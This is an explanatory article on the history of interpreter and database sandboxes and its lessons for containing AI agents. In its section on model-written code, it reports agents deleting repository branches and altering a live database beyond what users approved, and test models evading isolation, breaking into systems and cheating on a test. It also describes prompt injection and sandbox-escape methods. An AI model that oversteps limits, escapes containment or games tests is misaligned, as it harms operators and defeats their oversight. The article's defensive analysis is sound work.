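# What the history of interpreter and database sandboxes teaches about containing AI agents

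## Untrusted code, sandboxes and AI agents

A sandbox limits what a piece of code can read, change, contact or consume. People build sandboxes to run untrusted code, meaning a query, script or command whose author may be hostile, mistaken or manipulated. The host is the program or machine that runs the code. An escape happens when the code gains access that the sandbox should have denied.

Operators can rarely refuse to run untrusted code, because running it is the service they provide. A web browser executes scripts from every page its user opens. A database company runs customers' queries on machines that other customers share. The problem was already familiar in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used the word "confinement" for letting a "borrowed program" work on data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. AI agents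 have increased the number of borrowed programs. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that developers' machines now receive shell commands that language models generate, third-party scripts that agents fetch as they work, and tool plugins of unknown origin.

### Interpreters, engines and tool calls

An interpreter is a program that reads and runs code in a language such as Python or JavaScript. When the code uses a file or a network connection, the interpreter carries out the operation with the permissions of its own process, which is a running program with its own memory and its own rights on the machine. An in-process sandbox runs untrusted code in the same process as the host, so only the interpreter's internal rules keep the two apart.

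A database engine does similar work for queries, which are usually written in the language SQL. It compiles each query into steps, such as scanning a table and filtering the rows, then runs them. Many engines also offer functions that open files, even though SQL looks much narrower than Python. The documentation of DuckDB, an engine that runs inside another program's process, illustrates the danger with a short query that reads the machine's password file.

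An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the loop. The developer supplies a list of tools and the form of input each one takes. The model emits a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software, never the model itself, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The cycle repeats until the model stops making requests. Many agents get their tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as a database query through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

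The harm a tool call can do depends on the arguments the tool accepts. A tool that accepts only a customer number leaves little room for harm. One that accepts a SQL query, a Python program or a shell command is an interpreter for code written by a language model, so its host must run untrusted code safely, as browsers and databases had to before it.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

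Most programs start with far more power than they need. A script that a developer runs from a terminal can read the developer's documents and use their keys, though nobody decided that it should. Power that code has only because of the account or process it runs in is called ambient authority. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the credentials and permissions "automatically available in execution environments", a known key risk in agent systems.

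Ambient authority causes trouble even when the program holding it isn't malicious. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

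Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found that none was adequate. The compiler could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse the whole directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there. The compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate power and someone who lacks that power induces it to use the power for them.

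Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both name a resource and grant permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a reference to the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate reference to its statistics file. A user with no reference to the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

### What a sandbox protects, and three principles for building one

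*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, sorts security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. The corresponding aims are secrecy, integrity and availability, and a system can achieve one without the others. A read-only database connection protects the integrity of the records, yet a query can still copy every salary in the company, or run for so long that nobody else gets an answer. Availability needs a separate defence, the resource limit, which caps the time, memory, storage, calls or money a task may use.

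Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why sandboxes are hard to get right. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it means showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Lacking such proofs, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles drawn from experience, three of which matter most for sandboxes.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the powers the job requires. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, because the job doesn't require it. In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic applies the same reasoning to software agents, stating that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to live systems.

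The principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. In software, the principle favors an allowlist, which blocks everything not listed, over a denylist, which blocks only what is listed. Either list will contain mistakes, but users soon complain when an allowlist blocks something legitimate, while in normal use nobody may ever notice what a denylist wrongly lets through.

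Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery. If a system saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, a colleague can keep reading a file after its owner has withdrawn permission. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that sandboxing works only "if all relevant effects are mediated". It describes an agent system, IronClaw, that confines tools inside a restricted runtime when the agent calls them directly, but not when the call goes through an MCP server.

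### One request, five places to stop it

The password file on a Unix machine lists the user accounts. Modern systems keep the passwords elsewhere, but trying to read the file is still a common test of a sandbox because it is always there and nearly any program can read it. Suppose an agent sends its database tool a query to read this file. The host can stop the request at five places.

The host can check a query's text against a list of forbidden patterns before passing it to the engine. Because the check examines only the text, its author must predict what the engine will do with it. Arc, a product built on DuckDB, had a list of dangerous SQL patterns that omitted several file-reading functions. According to the security company Corgea, a researcher reported the gap in May 2026. The temporary fix added the missing names to the list. The lasting fix moved the restriction into the engine,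 which now opens only files in an allowlist of directories. A text check leaves the engine's powers intact, so one overlooked spelling can expose anything the engine can access.

A flag is a configuration setting that switches off part of an engine. DuckDB's *Safe Mode* describes one that disables access to external files, so queries can no longer attach a database file, copy data to or from files, or call the usual file-reading functions. The engine refuses these operations when it attempts them, however the query is worded. This works only if the query cannot change the flag back. In *DuckDB Security Constraints for Untrusted Query Execution*, Willison (2026) points to another setting that locks the configuration against hostile queries.

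Every relevant function must also check the flag, and one in DuckDB did not. CERT.dk's *fkie_cve-2024-41672* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, records that this function, which inspects data files, still returned their contents with external access switched off. Until the developers fixed it, the omission exposed files across the machine, including the record of the process's environment variables, where operators often keep credentials. The entry describes only reading files, so the flaw compromised secrecy.

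With an **engine hook**, the host supplies a function that the engine calls to check whether an operation is allowed. *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks* documents such a hook in SQLite, a small database engine that, like DuckDB, runs inside other programs. SQLite calls the function for each action it prepares while compiling a statement. SQLite's *Authorizer Return Codes* lets the host refuse either by aborting the whole statement with an error or by withholding the access and continuing silently. The manual for the programming language PHP, which exposes the same hook, notes that the silent refusal can hide single columns of a table from an untrusted user.

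A hook therefore allows much finer rules than a flag that covers all files. In the password-file case, the host's function could stop a query from attaching a file or calling a file-reading function. It could not check a file name that the query builds while running, because that name does not exist at compile time. The most likely mistakes are in the host's own code. According to PHP's manual, the hook is off by default and a connection holds only one, so installing a second removes the first. The function is also safer if it refuses by default, because forgetting an operation then only breaks some queries instead of letting untrusted code use that operation.

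The host can open the sales database itself and pass the untrusted code a **capability**, a reference that grants access to that one file. The UT Austin lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* use Unix file descriptors as the example. These are numbers that stand for open files, and a process cannot obtain a new file by guessing one; it must inherit the descriptor or receive it from another process. With only the sales database reference, the code's request for the password file fails without any check on the file's name. This works only if the host also prevents the code from asking the operating system to open files by name.

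The typical mistake is to grant too much access. For example, a reference to an entire disk also gives access to the password file. Anthropic came to see each entry on its network allowlist as a capability grant after finding that approving one address had also approved every function available there.

**An operating-system sandbox.** The last option is to put the sandbox outside the engine. A process has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, and the kernel can block the request regardless of the language the process runs. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock compiles fixed rules about files and networks into a form that the Linux kernel enforces, and leaves decisions that depend on the running program to a small supervisor. It adds about five milliseconds to a program's start and needs no administrator rights. The kernel can still block requests if untrusted code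 has completely taken over the interpreter, which is one reason browser makers moved web pages into separate processes.

However, when a process requests a file, the kernel has no information about which query or customer the request is for. It also cannot hide the salary column, because the engine must be able to read its own database. An overly broad rule exposes the files it covers, and a flaw in the kernel may expose the whole machine. DuckDB's documentation recommends combining its flags with an operating-system or container sandbox. Under a tight kernel rule, the function behind the 2024 flaw could have read only the few files that the rule allowed.

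### When the author is a model

Databases and browsers mostly faced human adversaries who wrote the code themselves. When a model writes the code, the danger can come from an outsider who plants text, from the model's own error, or from a model that pursues a goal nobody wanted. (A user may also direct an agent to do harm, but that is the old case of a human author, with the model as a typist.)

An outsider can use prompt injection to make an agent follow their instructions, by placing text in material the agent reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. SQL injection, an older attack, also passes off data as instructions, but parameterised queries prevent it by sending the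 data separately, so the database engine never interprets it as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it, whoever wrote it.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair the compiler by giving it separate references, but no comparable repair exists inside a model. A denylist of suspicious phrases fails because an attacker can reword them endlessly. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and constraining those tools with safeguards that do not rely on a model. A model processing a party's information should also drop to that party's privileges, a simple rule that David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

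An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, distinguishes honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, from overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the task but goes beyond what the user would approve. The company's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted to change the structure of a live database. Such an agent is not trying to defeat the sandbox, but it may still use a credential it finds, so ambient authority is dangerous here too.

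Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see the remaining case, a misaligned model with a goal of its own, in practice. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models under internal testing got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) points to related incidents at Anthropic and Google. OpenAI attributes much of the July behaviour to attempts to cheat on the test, so it is debatable whether the models had goals of their own in Anthropic's sense. The answer makes little difference to the designer of a sandbox, since the models searched for weaknesses and exploited them as a capable human intruder would.

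A firm boundary in the environment helps against all of these adversaries. Anthropic observes that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can send them out, whatever the cause. Training and filters only change what a model tends to do. How strong the boundary must be depends on the adversary, since a rule that stops an accidental deletion may not stop a model that spends days looking for a way round it. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI now requires workloads that execute code from its models to run in stronger sandboxes, as it does for any other untrusted code.

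## Java's Security Manager: permission checks inside the runtime

Java, which Sun Microsystems released in the mid-1990s, let web pages include small programs called applets. A browser downloaded an applet and ran it inside the Java runtime, the software that loads and executes Java code. An applet could come from anyone, so Java 1.0 included an in-process sandbox built around an engine hook, the Security Manager. Methods in Java's standard library called the Security Manager before opening a file or a network connection, and it could block the operation.

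*JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the proposal that began the Security Manager's retirement, calls the original rule a "bright line". Code already on the machine could use everything, while applets had no access to the file system or the network. Java 1.0 had only eight library packages, few enough that its developers could put a check before each dangerous operation.

The checks also depended on the language itself. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) explains that a Java program cannot treat a number as a memory address or read past the end of an array. An applet therefore could not change the runtime's memory directly. It also could not make system calls directly, so it had to go through library methods that contained the checks.

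The strict division between trusted local code and untrusted applets soon proved too coarse. Sun introduced signed applets, which could receive the same trust as local code. Java 1.1 also gave trusted code new powers, such as database connections, though few programs needed all of them. In Java 1.2 the developers rebuilt the Security Manager around least privilege. All code started out untrusted, and a policy file granted specific permissions to code from specific sources. The developers now aimed to limit the damage from accidental flaws in ordinary programs as well as to stop malicious applets.

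### Stack inspection and doPrivileged

When pieces of code in one process have different permissions, the runtime has to decide whose permissions apply. For example, a plug-in that isn't allowed to read files might call a library that is. Java solves this with a technique called stack inspection.

The runtime's call stack holds a record, called a frame, for each method that has been called but has not yet returned. When a sensitive library method requests a permission check, the runtime goes through the frames from newest to oldest and looks up the permissions of the code behind each one. If any caller lacks the permission, the runtime raises an error and the operation does not happen. A plug-in without permission to open a file therefore can't open it by calling a library that has permission.

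Sometimes, though, a library has to do something that its callers aren't allowed to do. Mullan and Buckley give an example in *JEP 486*, the later proposal that disabled the Security Manager. When a program requests the local time, Java's date library has to read a time-zone file, even if the program doesn't have permission to read files.

Suppose a plug-in calls a calendar library, which calls a date library, which tries to open the time-zone file. Only the date library has permission to read that file.

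| Caller, newest first | May read the file? | Ordinary call | Call using doPrivileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date library | Yes | Passes | Passes, and the walk stops: access granted |
| Calendar library | No | Fails: access refused | Not checked |
| Plug-in | No | Not reached | Not checked |

An operator could try to fix the ordinary call by giving the calendar library permission to read the file. The walk would then go one frame further and fail at the plug-in, so the plug-in would need the permission too. Mullan calls this the "viral growth of permissions". It defeats least privilege because code ends up with permissions it never uses for its own work.

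Java's doPrivileged method solves the problem by stopping the stack walk early. The date library puts the file access inside a doPrivileged call, and the runtime checks callers only as far back as the library. The runtime still checks any code the library calls from inside that block, because that code's frames are newer. If the library called the plug-in there, the plug-in would not gain the library's permissions.

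### Confused deputies in the library

The date library's use of doPrivileged is safe because the plug-in cannot influence which file the library opens. Now suppose a developer adds an argument for the file's location so users can supply their own time-zone data. The plug-in passes the location of the password file. The stack walk still stops at the date library, which has permission to read any file, and the library returns the contents.

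The date library has become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The developer can repair it by going back to a fixed file. If callers need to choose the file, the library should open it outside the doPrivileged block, so that the stack walk reaches the caller and checks its permissions too.

Attackers found many deputies of this general kind. For *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits for flaws catalogued between 2003 and 2013. They ran each one in an isolated environment, discarded those that failed and merged the duplicates, which left 61. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three leaked information and two attacked availability. A complete bypass gave the attacker at least the ambient authority of the user running Java.

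Many escapes removed every restriction, partly because the Security Manager ran in the same process as the code it restricted. The runtime kept it in a single private field, and if that field was null, the library skipped every check. Attackers therefore often tried to switch the manager off instead of defeating its checks one at a time.

Confused deputies played a part in 22 of the 61 exploits, but mostly not through doPrivileged. Some library methods checked only their immediate caller instead of the whole stack, and skipped a permission check if that caller belonged to Java's own library. Untrusted code could exploit this by getting a library method to make the call on its behalf. Only four exploits, all against IBM's version of Java, used library code that explicitly raised its privileges. A developer who writes doPrivileged at least knows that the code needs a careful look, and Holzinger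 and colleagues suggest that explicit grants of privilege are easier to control than implicit ones, though they call for more evidence.

Another three exploits got trusted code to carry out the attacker's operation on a thread whose stack never contained the attacker's code. Every frame passed the check, because a stack records only calls in progress, not all the code that influenced what happens next. *Beyond Stack Inspection*, by Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, had already noted that earlier work showed the model to be flawed. One proposed remedy was to also consider methods that had already returned.

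Java protected its most dangerous internal classes differently, by preventing untrusted code from obtaining references to them. Under this capability scheme, code that did obtain a reference faced no further check. Of the 61 exploits, 32 used such classes. The library had become so large that its developers struggled to prevent every leaked reference, and the number of restricted packages grew from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a later release of Java 8. Holzinger and colleagues would have preferred proper permission checks on these classes.

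Patches often blocked only the reported method of attack. One exploit for a 2013 flaw in Java 7 worked on a later version of Java 8 after minor changes.

The sample is biased, since 52 of the original 87 exploits came from one research company, Security Explorations. The proportions therefore reflect what researchers looked for and published, and may not match what criminals used. Criminals did attack Java. Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute that took part in the study, described it as their number one attack vector in 2013 and 2014.

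### Why the maintainers removed it

By 2021 applets had largely disappeared. Oracle, which had taken over Java from Sun, removed the browser plug-in that ran them from its Java Development Kit (JDK) in 2018. In 2021, Java 17 marked the Security Manager for removal, and Java 18 then stopped programs from installing a Security Manager while running unless the user explicitly allowed it.

JDK 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager. In *Integrated*, Mullan (2024) announced in November that the change had been added to the code, and estimated that about 95% of the change was edits to tests and specifications. According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, starting Java with the Security Manager now produces an error, and the program exits. Mullan and Buckley also made the remaining checking methods refuse every request. If these methods had approved everything, an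 application that still relied on them could have kept running insecurely without its maintainer noticing.

The maintainers argued mainly that the Security Manager took too much work to maintain. Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their privileges. The methods and constructors that could refuse a request were spread over 73 packages, while all of Java 1.0 had eight. About 4,000 tests covered the mechanism. Developers had to review every change to these methods and design every new library feature with the Security Manager in mind, even though it was off by default and almost nobody turned it on.

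Mullan also points out that some permissions allowed a series of operations that were each safe but whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission, so getting each check right in isolation was not enough.

Policies were also hard for users to write. In one of Mullan's examples, a developer wants to let an application read files only from a particular directory. Granting that permission isn't enough, because the Security Manager also blocks any other sensitive operation, such as writing files, until the developer lists it. The policy language had no way to allow everything except reading files. An allowlist is the safer design, but here it required developers to know every sensitive operation in their own code and in the libraries it used.

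*Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (2021), an Inside Java article by a member of Oracle's Java team, adds that the list depended on how those libraries worked internally. Any update could change the list, so the developer had to work it out again after each one.

In the forum post *Customize Java security manager settings (provide ability to turn it off)*, a developer writing a login plug-in for the search engine Elasticsearch asked how to turn the Security Manager off. Permissions had to go in the plug-in's policy, and the code had to use `doPrivileged`. A caching library still failed because it did some of its work on background threads, in code the developer could not change.

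Mullan and Buckley report that most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager "blindly grant all permissions to their code". They base this on their experience and cite no survey or count of users. They also note that Java 17's warnings caused hardly any discussion and that several projects, including the web server Tomcat, dropped support. This makes a good case that few applications used the Security Manager, but it can't show how much the remaining users depended on it.

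Another complaint was that the Security Manager was slow. Mullan blames its complex access-control algorithm for a slowdown that was often unacceptable. A defence of the Security Manager published by Foojay, a site for Java developers, disputes that the stack walk was the cause.

The maintainers also argued that the threat had changed, because servers mostly run code that their operators trust, and attackers send malicious data that makes this code misbehave. By Mullan's count, the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on an industry list from 2020. It could sometimes limit what an attacker did after exploiting a weakness, which was the use its defenders most wanted to keep.

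### What users lost and what they built instead

Some users depended on the Security Manager. Kestra, a company that makes software for running workflows, offers more than 500 plug-ins, and customers can add their own. In *New candidate JEP*, Mathieu (2024) told Java's developers that Kestra used the Security Manager to stop plug-ins from starting threads or processes, shutting down the whole runtime, or reading files outside their working directory. In *JEP 411*, Cailloux (2022), a university teacher, described using it to keep students' programs from altering the machine that graded them.

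Buckley (2024), in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, classed Kestra's checks as "intercepting" library calls and referred Mathieu to JEP 486. In that proposal, Mullan and Buckley say the maintainers tried several designs for a replacement hook and found the needs too varied to justify one. They add that truly malicious code has "innumerable ways" to get round such interception. As an alternative, they provide a sample Java agent that blocks attempts to shut down the runtime. A Java agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a program that rewrites another Java program's code as it loads.

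Mathieu replied in the same thread that a shutdown was tolerable because ordinary monitoring would catch it. File access worried him more, since Java has several ways to open a file and an agent would have to cover them all. Each company that ran plug-ins would now have to find every entry point itself, a task the maintainers had given up because it took too much work.

The maintainers recommended an operating-system sandbox for whole applications. The Inside Java article explains why by contrasting rules that depend on the chain of callers with rules that apply to the entire process. Caller-dependent rules are more flexible and can let a trusted library write a file that a plug-in may not, but they are so complicated that most people avoid them or get them wrong. A container or virtual machine applies the same limits to everything inside it, including native machine code, which Java's own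 checks don't cover. For plug-ins that are trusted but may make mistakes, the article suggests exposing only a small set of permitted methods.

Developers of the search engine Solr disagreed about whether an outer sandbox was enough. The project had adopted the Security Manager to reduce the effect of attacks, especially those that get a server to run an attacker's code. But an Apache Solr bug report describes how one team's backups failed after an upgrade because the new default policy did not cover a backup directory that the team had already approved in Solr's settings.

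Høydahl (2026), a Solr developer, nevertheless said the file restrictions had "saved us many a CVE" (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws), though he did not list the cases. A colleague objected that the Security Manager had only ever been a second line of defence, and that operators could get the same protection from existing operating-system tools. Høydahl asked how many small and medium-sized organisations really set those up. He also preferred restricting file and network access centrally to fixing more than 100 separate places in Solr's code.

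Both developers have a point, and their disagreement is partly about who does the work. A sandbox that ships with the product protects customers who never configure anything, but the product's developers have to maintain it. Pressler (2021) argued similarly for Oracle's side in *JEP 411, removal of finalizers, a path forward*, writing that users feel the loss of a feature directly, while the harm from keeping it is less visible.

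The search engines have mostly kept a sandbox inside the process. *Finding Alternatives to Security Manager* (Kumar and Perkins, 2025) describes the options considered for OpenSearch, which were restrictions in the Linux service manager, a different Java runtime, and a Java agent. OpenSearch replaced the Security Manager in version 3.0, and its Java agent became the model for Solr's. By mid-2026 Høydahl, posting as janhoy, had a pull request for the Solr agent ready for review, with 5,454 added lines in 62 files. The agent covers file access, network access, starting processes and shutting down the runtime. By default it only warns about violations, so operators have to choose to block them.

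Elasticsearch has moved to a system of "entitlements". According to Elastic's *Creating classic plugins*, this system gives individual Java modules permission to perform sensitive operations, partly to limit the damage if an attacker runs code on the server. Entitlements still have the limits of an in-process sandbox. Elastic warns plug-in developers that native code, once a plug-in has permission to load it, may alter the runtime or bypass file and network restrictions.

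## Python: attempts to confine code inside the interpreter

Python's developers gave up on an in-process sandbox in 2003, about two decades before Java's did. Others have tried again since, and a recent attempt runs code that AI agents write. All of these attempts faced the difficulty of introspection, a Python program's ability to examine itself as it runs. A program can look up the class an object belongs to, the data inside a function, or the functions that called it. Debuggers and testing tools depend on this ability, but untrusted code can use it to look for a way out of the sandbox.

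### rexec and Bastion

Python's standard library used to include two modules for running untrusted code, rexec and Bastion. The official documentation, Python's *Restricted Execution*, describes a "padded cell" that trusted code builds around untrusted code. The trusted code, or supervisor, replaces sensitive functions with safer ones that have the same names. For example, it might supply a file-opening function that can only read files in one directory and returns an error for anything else. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used the two modules to run applets.

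The interpreter also had to distinguish code in the cell from trusted code. It did this by checking the table of built-in functions that every piece of Python code refers to. If the table was not the standard one, the interpreter restricted the code and hid certain attributes, which are named pieces of data attached to an object. One hidden attribute gives access from a function to all the global variables of the module that defined it.

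The hidden attributes formed a denylist, so the developers had to know every attribute that led out of the sandbox. Python 2.2 made this much harder by merging built-in types with the classes that programmers define. In *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, Python's creator, van Rossum (2002), acknowledged that restricted code could now modify one of these "new-style classes" if the supervisor passed it in. Another developer expected changes on this scale to be rare, but van Rossum replied that "every change is a potential security hole."

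rexec already had weaknesses. Developers had known for some time that code could defeat it by tampering with the table of built-in functions, according to van Rossum (2002), in *Security hole in rexec?*, whose standing advice was not to trust it. One correspondent objected that the public documentation still presented rexec as safe while the developers warned each other against it.

In January 2003, van Rossum announced in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* that both modules would be disabled because the project lacked the resources to fix them. This also affected the PostgreSQL database, whose Python functions relied on rexec (*Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*). Python 3 removed rexec.

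A developer known as Tav tried to revive restricted mode in 2009, in a discussion that van Rossum (2009) started. Tav blamed rexec's failure on its use of classes and proposed giving untrusted code only functions, which would serve as capabilities. He thought a six-line patch could close the remaining holes. Benjamin Peterson doubted that Python's developers would want to maintain the restrictions as the language changed. Van Rossum was willing to add some of the restrictions, partly because Tav planned to run the code on Google's App Engine, which had its own outer sandbox. Tav then challenged the developers to break a sandbox built on these ideas, and they soon broke it.

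### Three years of pysandbox

Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, thought Tav had found something worth pursuing. He released pysandbox in June 2010 and hoped eventually to put it into CPython, the standard interpreter, which is written in C. Some colleagues had told him it could not work, and *The pysandbox project is broken* (Coghlan, 2013) describes the project as his attempt to prove them wrong.

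pysandbox ran untrusted code in a new, empty namespace, so the code started without access to the host's variables. According to Stinner (2011), in *Python jails*, it used an allowlist for built-in functions and a denylist for object attributes. Stinner also connected it to a chat bot on a French Python channel, where the users mostly tried to break it.

The first escape came three months after the release. Untrusted code could change the table of built-in functions, much as it could in rexec, and so alter the functions the sandbox relied on. Stinner blocked the usual ways of removing an entry from a dictionary, the Python data structure that holds the table. Someone then found another method that changed the table, and Stinner blocked it too.

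In 2013, participants in a security challenge found two more escapes in less than a day. One used a built-in function that compiles source code. When the source contains a mistake, Python's error report includes the faulty line, so untrusted code could use the function to read files it had no permission to open. The other used an error report to reach the trusted code's stack frames and, through them, its global variables. Stinner blocked the compile function by default and cut off access to the frames.

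These fixes worked, but that November he gave up on the design. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) calls it "broken by design" and treats the compiling flaw as proof. Blocking the functions that open files is not enough if an unrelated function can also read them. This is a failure of complete mediation, and he was unlikely to find every such function. He pointed out that two directories of CPython's source held more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug anywhere in the interpreter could be enough to let code escape.

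Van Rossum praised Stinner for publishing a negative result, but developers kept trying. When one of them invited people to break a new Python sandbox in 2016, Stinner called attempts to sandbox code inside the interpreter a waste of time. Fijalkowski (2016) endorsed his message in *Challenge*.

### Why one reference is enough

Suppose a host gives untrusted code one harmless function that looks up the price of a product. The function is an object with a link to the global variables of the module that defined it, and that module may have imported another that can start programs or open files. The host has removed the file-opening function from the code's namespace, but the code can reach an equivalent by following links from the price function. Similarly, an object's class can lead to other classes, and an exception's traceback can lead to the host's stack frames.

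In the 2009 discussion, Ivan Krstić demonstrated the problem by putting a password inside a function that returned only a scrambled version of it. Without Tav's patch, untrusted code could read the original password from the function's internal data.

Capabilities don't work in CPython as Hardy intended, because a reference to one resource may also let code reach everything that resource was built from.

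The difficulty of sandboxing Python comes more from CPython than from the language. A participant in the forum thread *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities* argues that Python could be sandboxed, perhaps with a different interpreter, but not inside CPython, because of how CPython works and how much its introspection reveals.

CPython later gained engine-level "audit hooks", proposed in *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), which let security tools observe and optionally limit what the interpreter does. According to Python's documentation, quoted in the thread *Built-in security subsystem*, these hooks are not suitable for a sandbox because malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks added from Python.

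### How each protection broke ordinary code

Introspection links are hard to block because the interpreter and ordinary programs use many of the same objects. Stinner wanted to keep the built-in functions in a special protected table, but CPython required a real dictionary, which he could protect only by restricting operations on every dictionary. As a result, code inside pysandbox could no longer even delete a dictionary entry in the normal way.

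Other protections caused similar problems. Blocking access to stack frames made sandboxed programs harder to debug. Stinner blocked another attribute because code could use it to crash the interpreter, then had to allow it again on Python 2.5 because of a different bug. Users couldn't choose which protections to keep, because the sandbox needed all of them. By the end, Stinner thought pysandbox was impractical for anything more complex than a short sum.

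The time limit had failed as well. Stinner removed it because it could not stop long calculations inside functions written in C. pysandbox therefore had no effective defence against code that kept the processor busy.

### Putting Python inside the sandbox

Stinner began a redesign that ran untrusted code in a separate process. This made it easier to cap memory and output and to enforce a time limit, and a crash in that code would no longer crash the host. But passing objects between the processes was often difficult, because each object had to be converted into data and rebuilt on the other side. His final advice was to run the entire Python process inside an external sandbox, for example with seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which requests a process can make to the kernel.

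PyPy, an alternative version of Python, takes a similar approach without relying on the operating system. It runs the Python code in a sandboxed process that cannot open a file or a network connection itself. When the code tries to, the sandboxed process writes the name of the operation and its arguments to a pipe, a channel to a second process, and waits. The second process, a trusted controller, decides how to answer.

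If the code asks for the password file, for instance, the controller looks for that name in a virtual directory tree that it defines. It can return an error or the contents of a harmless file. When the controller opens a file, it gives the code a number that only the controller can interpret, so the code never holds a real operating-system file handle. The controller can also limit memory and running time. Introspection is of little help to the code, because none of the objects the code can reach has direct access to the machine.

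The code could still try to corrupt the process's memory. PyPy's documentation warns that Python code can crash CPython in many obscure ways, and that a determined attacker can turn almost any such crash into a vulnerability. PyPy's sandboxed version adds memory bounds checks. Its safety still depends on the tools that generate its C code being correct, but those tools are much less code to trust than all of CPython.

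The controller was experimental and did not support every operation, and most built-in modules were switched off. PyPy now labels this version old and unmaintained, though its developers started work on a replacement. Someone also has to decide what the controller should allow. Coghlan (2014) notes in *Reviving restricted mode?* that a sandbox that denies everything is fairly easy to build but not very useful. Allowing only some activities is harder, because access "can often be leveraged into greater access than was intended".

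### smolagents: an executor for code that models write

AI agents have given developers a new reason to run untrusted Python. Most agents request one tool at a time, but an agent built with Hugging Face's smolagents library can write a short program that calls several tools, loops over the results and stores them for later. The project's page, *smolagents*, reports that this takes 30% fewer steps, and so 30% fewer calls to the model, than the usual format.

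A 2025 version of the project's guide, Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, says that these programs run on the developer's own machine by default. It lists four ways the code could be harmful: the model makes a mistake, the model has been compromised, a web page contains a prompt injection, or someone misuses an agent that is open to the public.

To reduce the risk, Hugging Face wrote its own interpreter, the local Python executor. It breaks a program into a tree of operations and carries them out one by one, raising an error at any operation its developers haven't defined. It allows imports only from a list and stops a loop after a million iterations. This design is stricter than pysandbox's because it uses an allowlist for the language itself. But the executor is still an in-process sandbox, and it imports ordinary Python modules. Even Python's random-number module contains a link to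 the module that controls the operating system, so the executor has to check both the import and what code can reach through it.

Developers can also weaken the allowlist by adding to it. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, found that an example in Hugging Face's own course allowed popular data libraries. In Williams's tests, these libraries let an agent read and write files on the machine, though not every time. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, a program allowed to use an image library could fill the disk by saving 10,000 pictures, far below the limit of a million iterations per loop.

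### The flaws of 2025 and 2026

CVE-2025-5120, published in July 2025, was a complete escape that let an attacker run any code on the host. According to *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the executor checked code before and during execution, but attackers could get out through modules and functions on its allowlist. Version 1.17.0 fixed the flaw. The release notes, copied by NewReleases, describe a change that stops code from reaching a module's submodules indirectly through attributes.

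Published severity scores for this flaw range from 7.6 to 10 out of 10 because they rest on different assumptions. The lowest is in OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), which reproduces the original record in a database of open-source flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), an advisory for Python packages, gives 9.9, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) gives 10.

| Source of the score | Score | Does a user have to do something first? | Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Loss of secrecy |
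|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV, original record | 7.6 | Yes | No | Low |
| OSV, Python advisory | 9.9 | No | Yes | Low |
| GitLab | 10 | No | Yes | High |

The lowest score is hard to reconcile with the description of the flaw, because code that escapes a sandbox can, by definition, affect things outside it.

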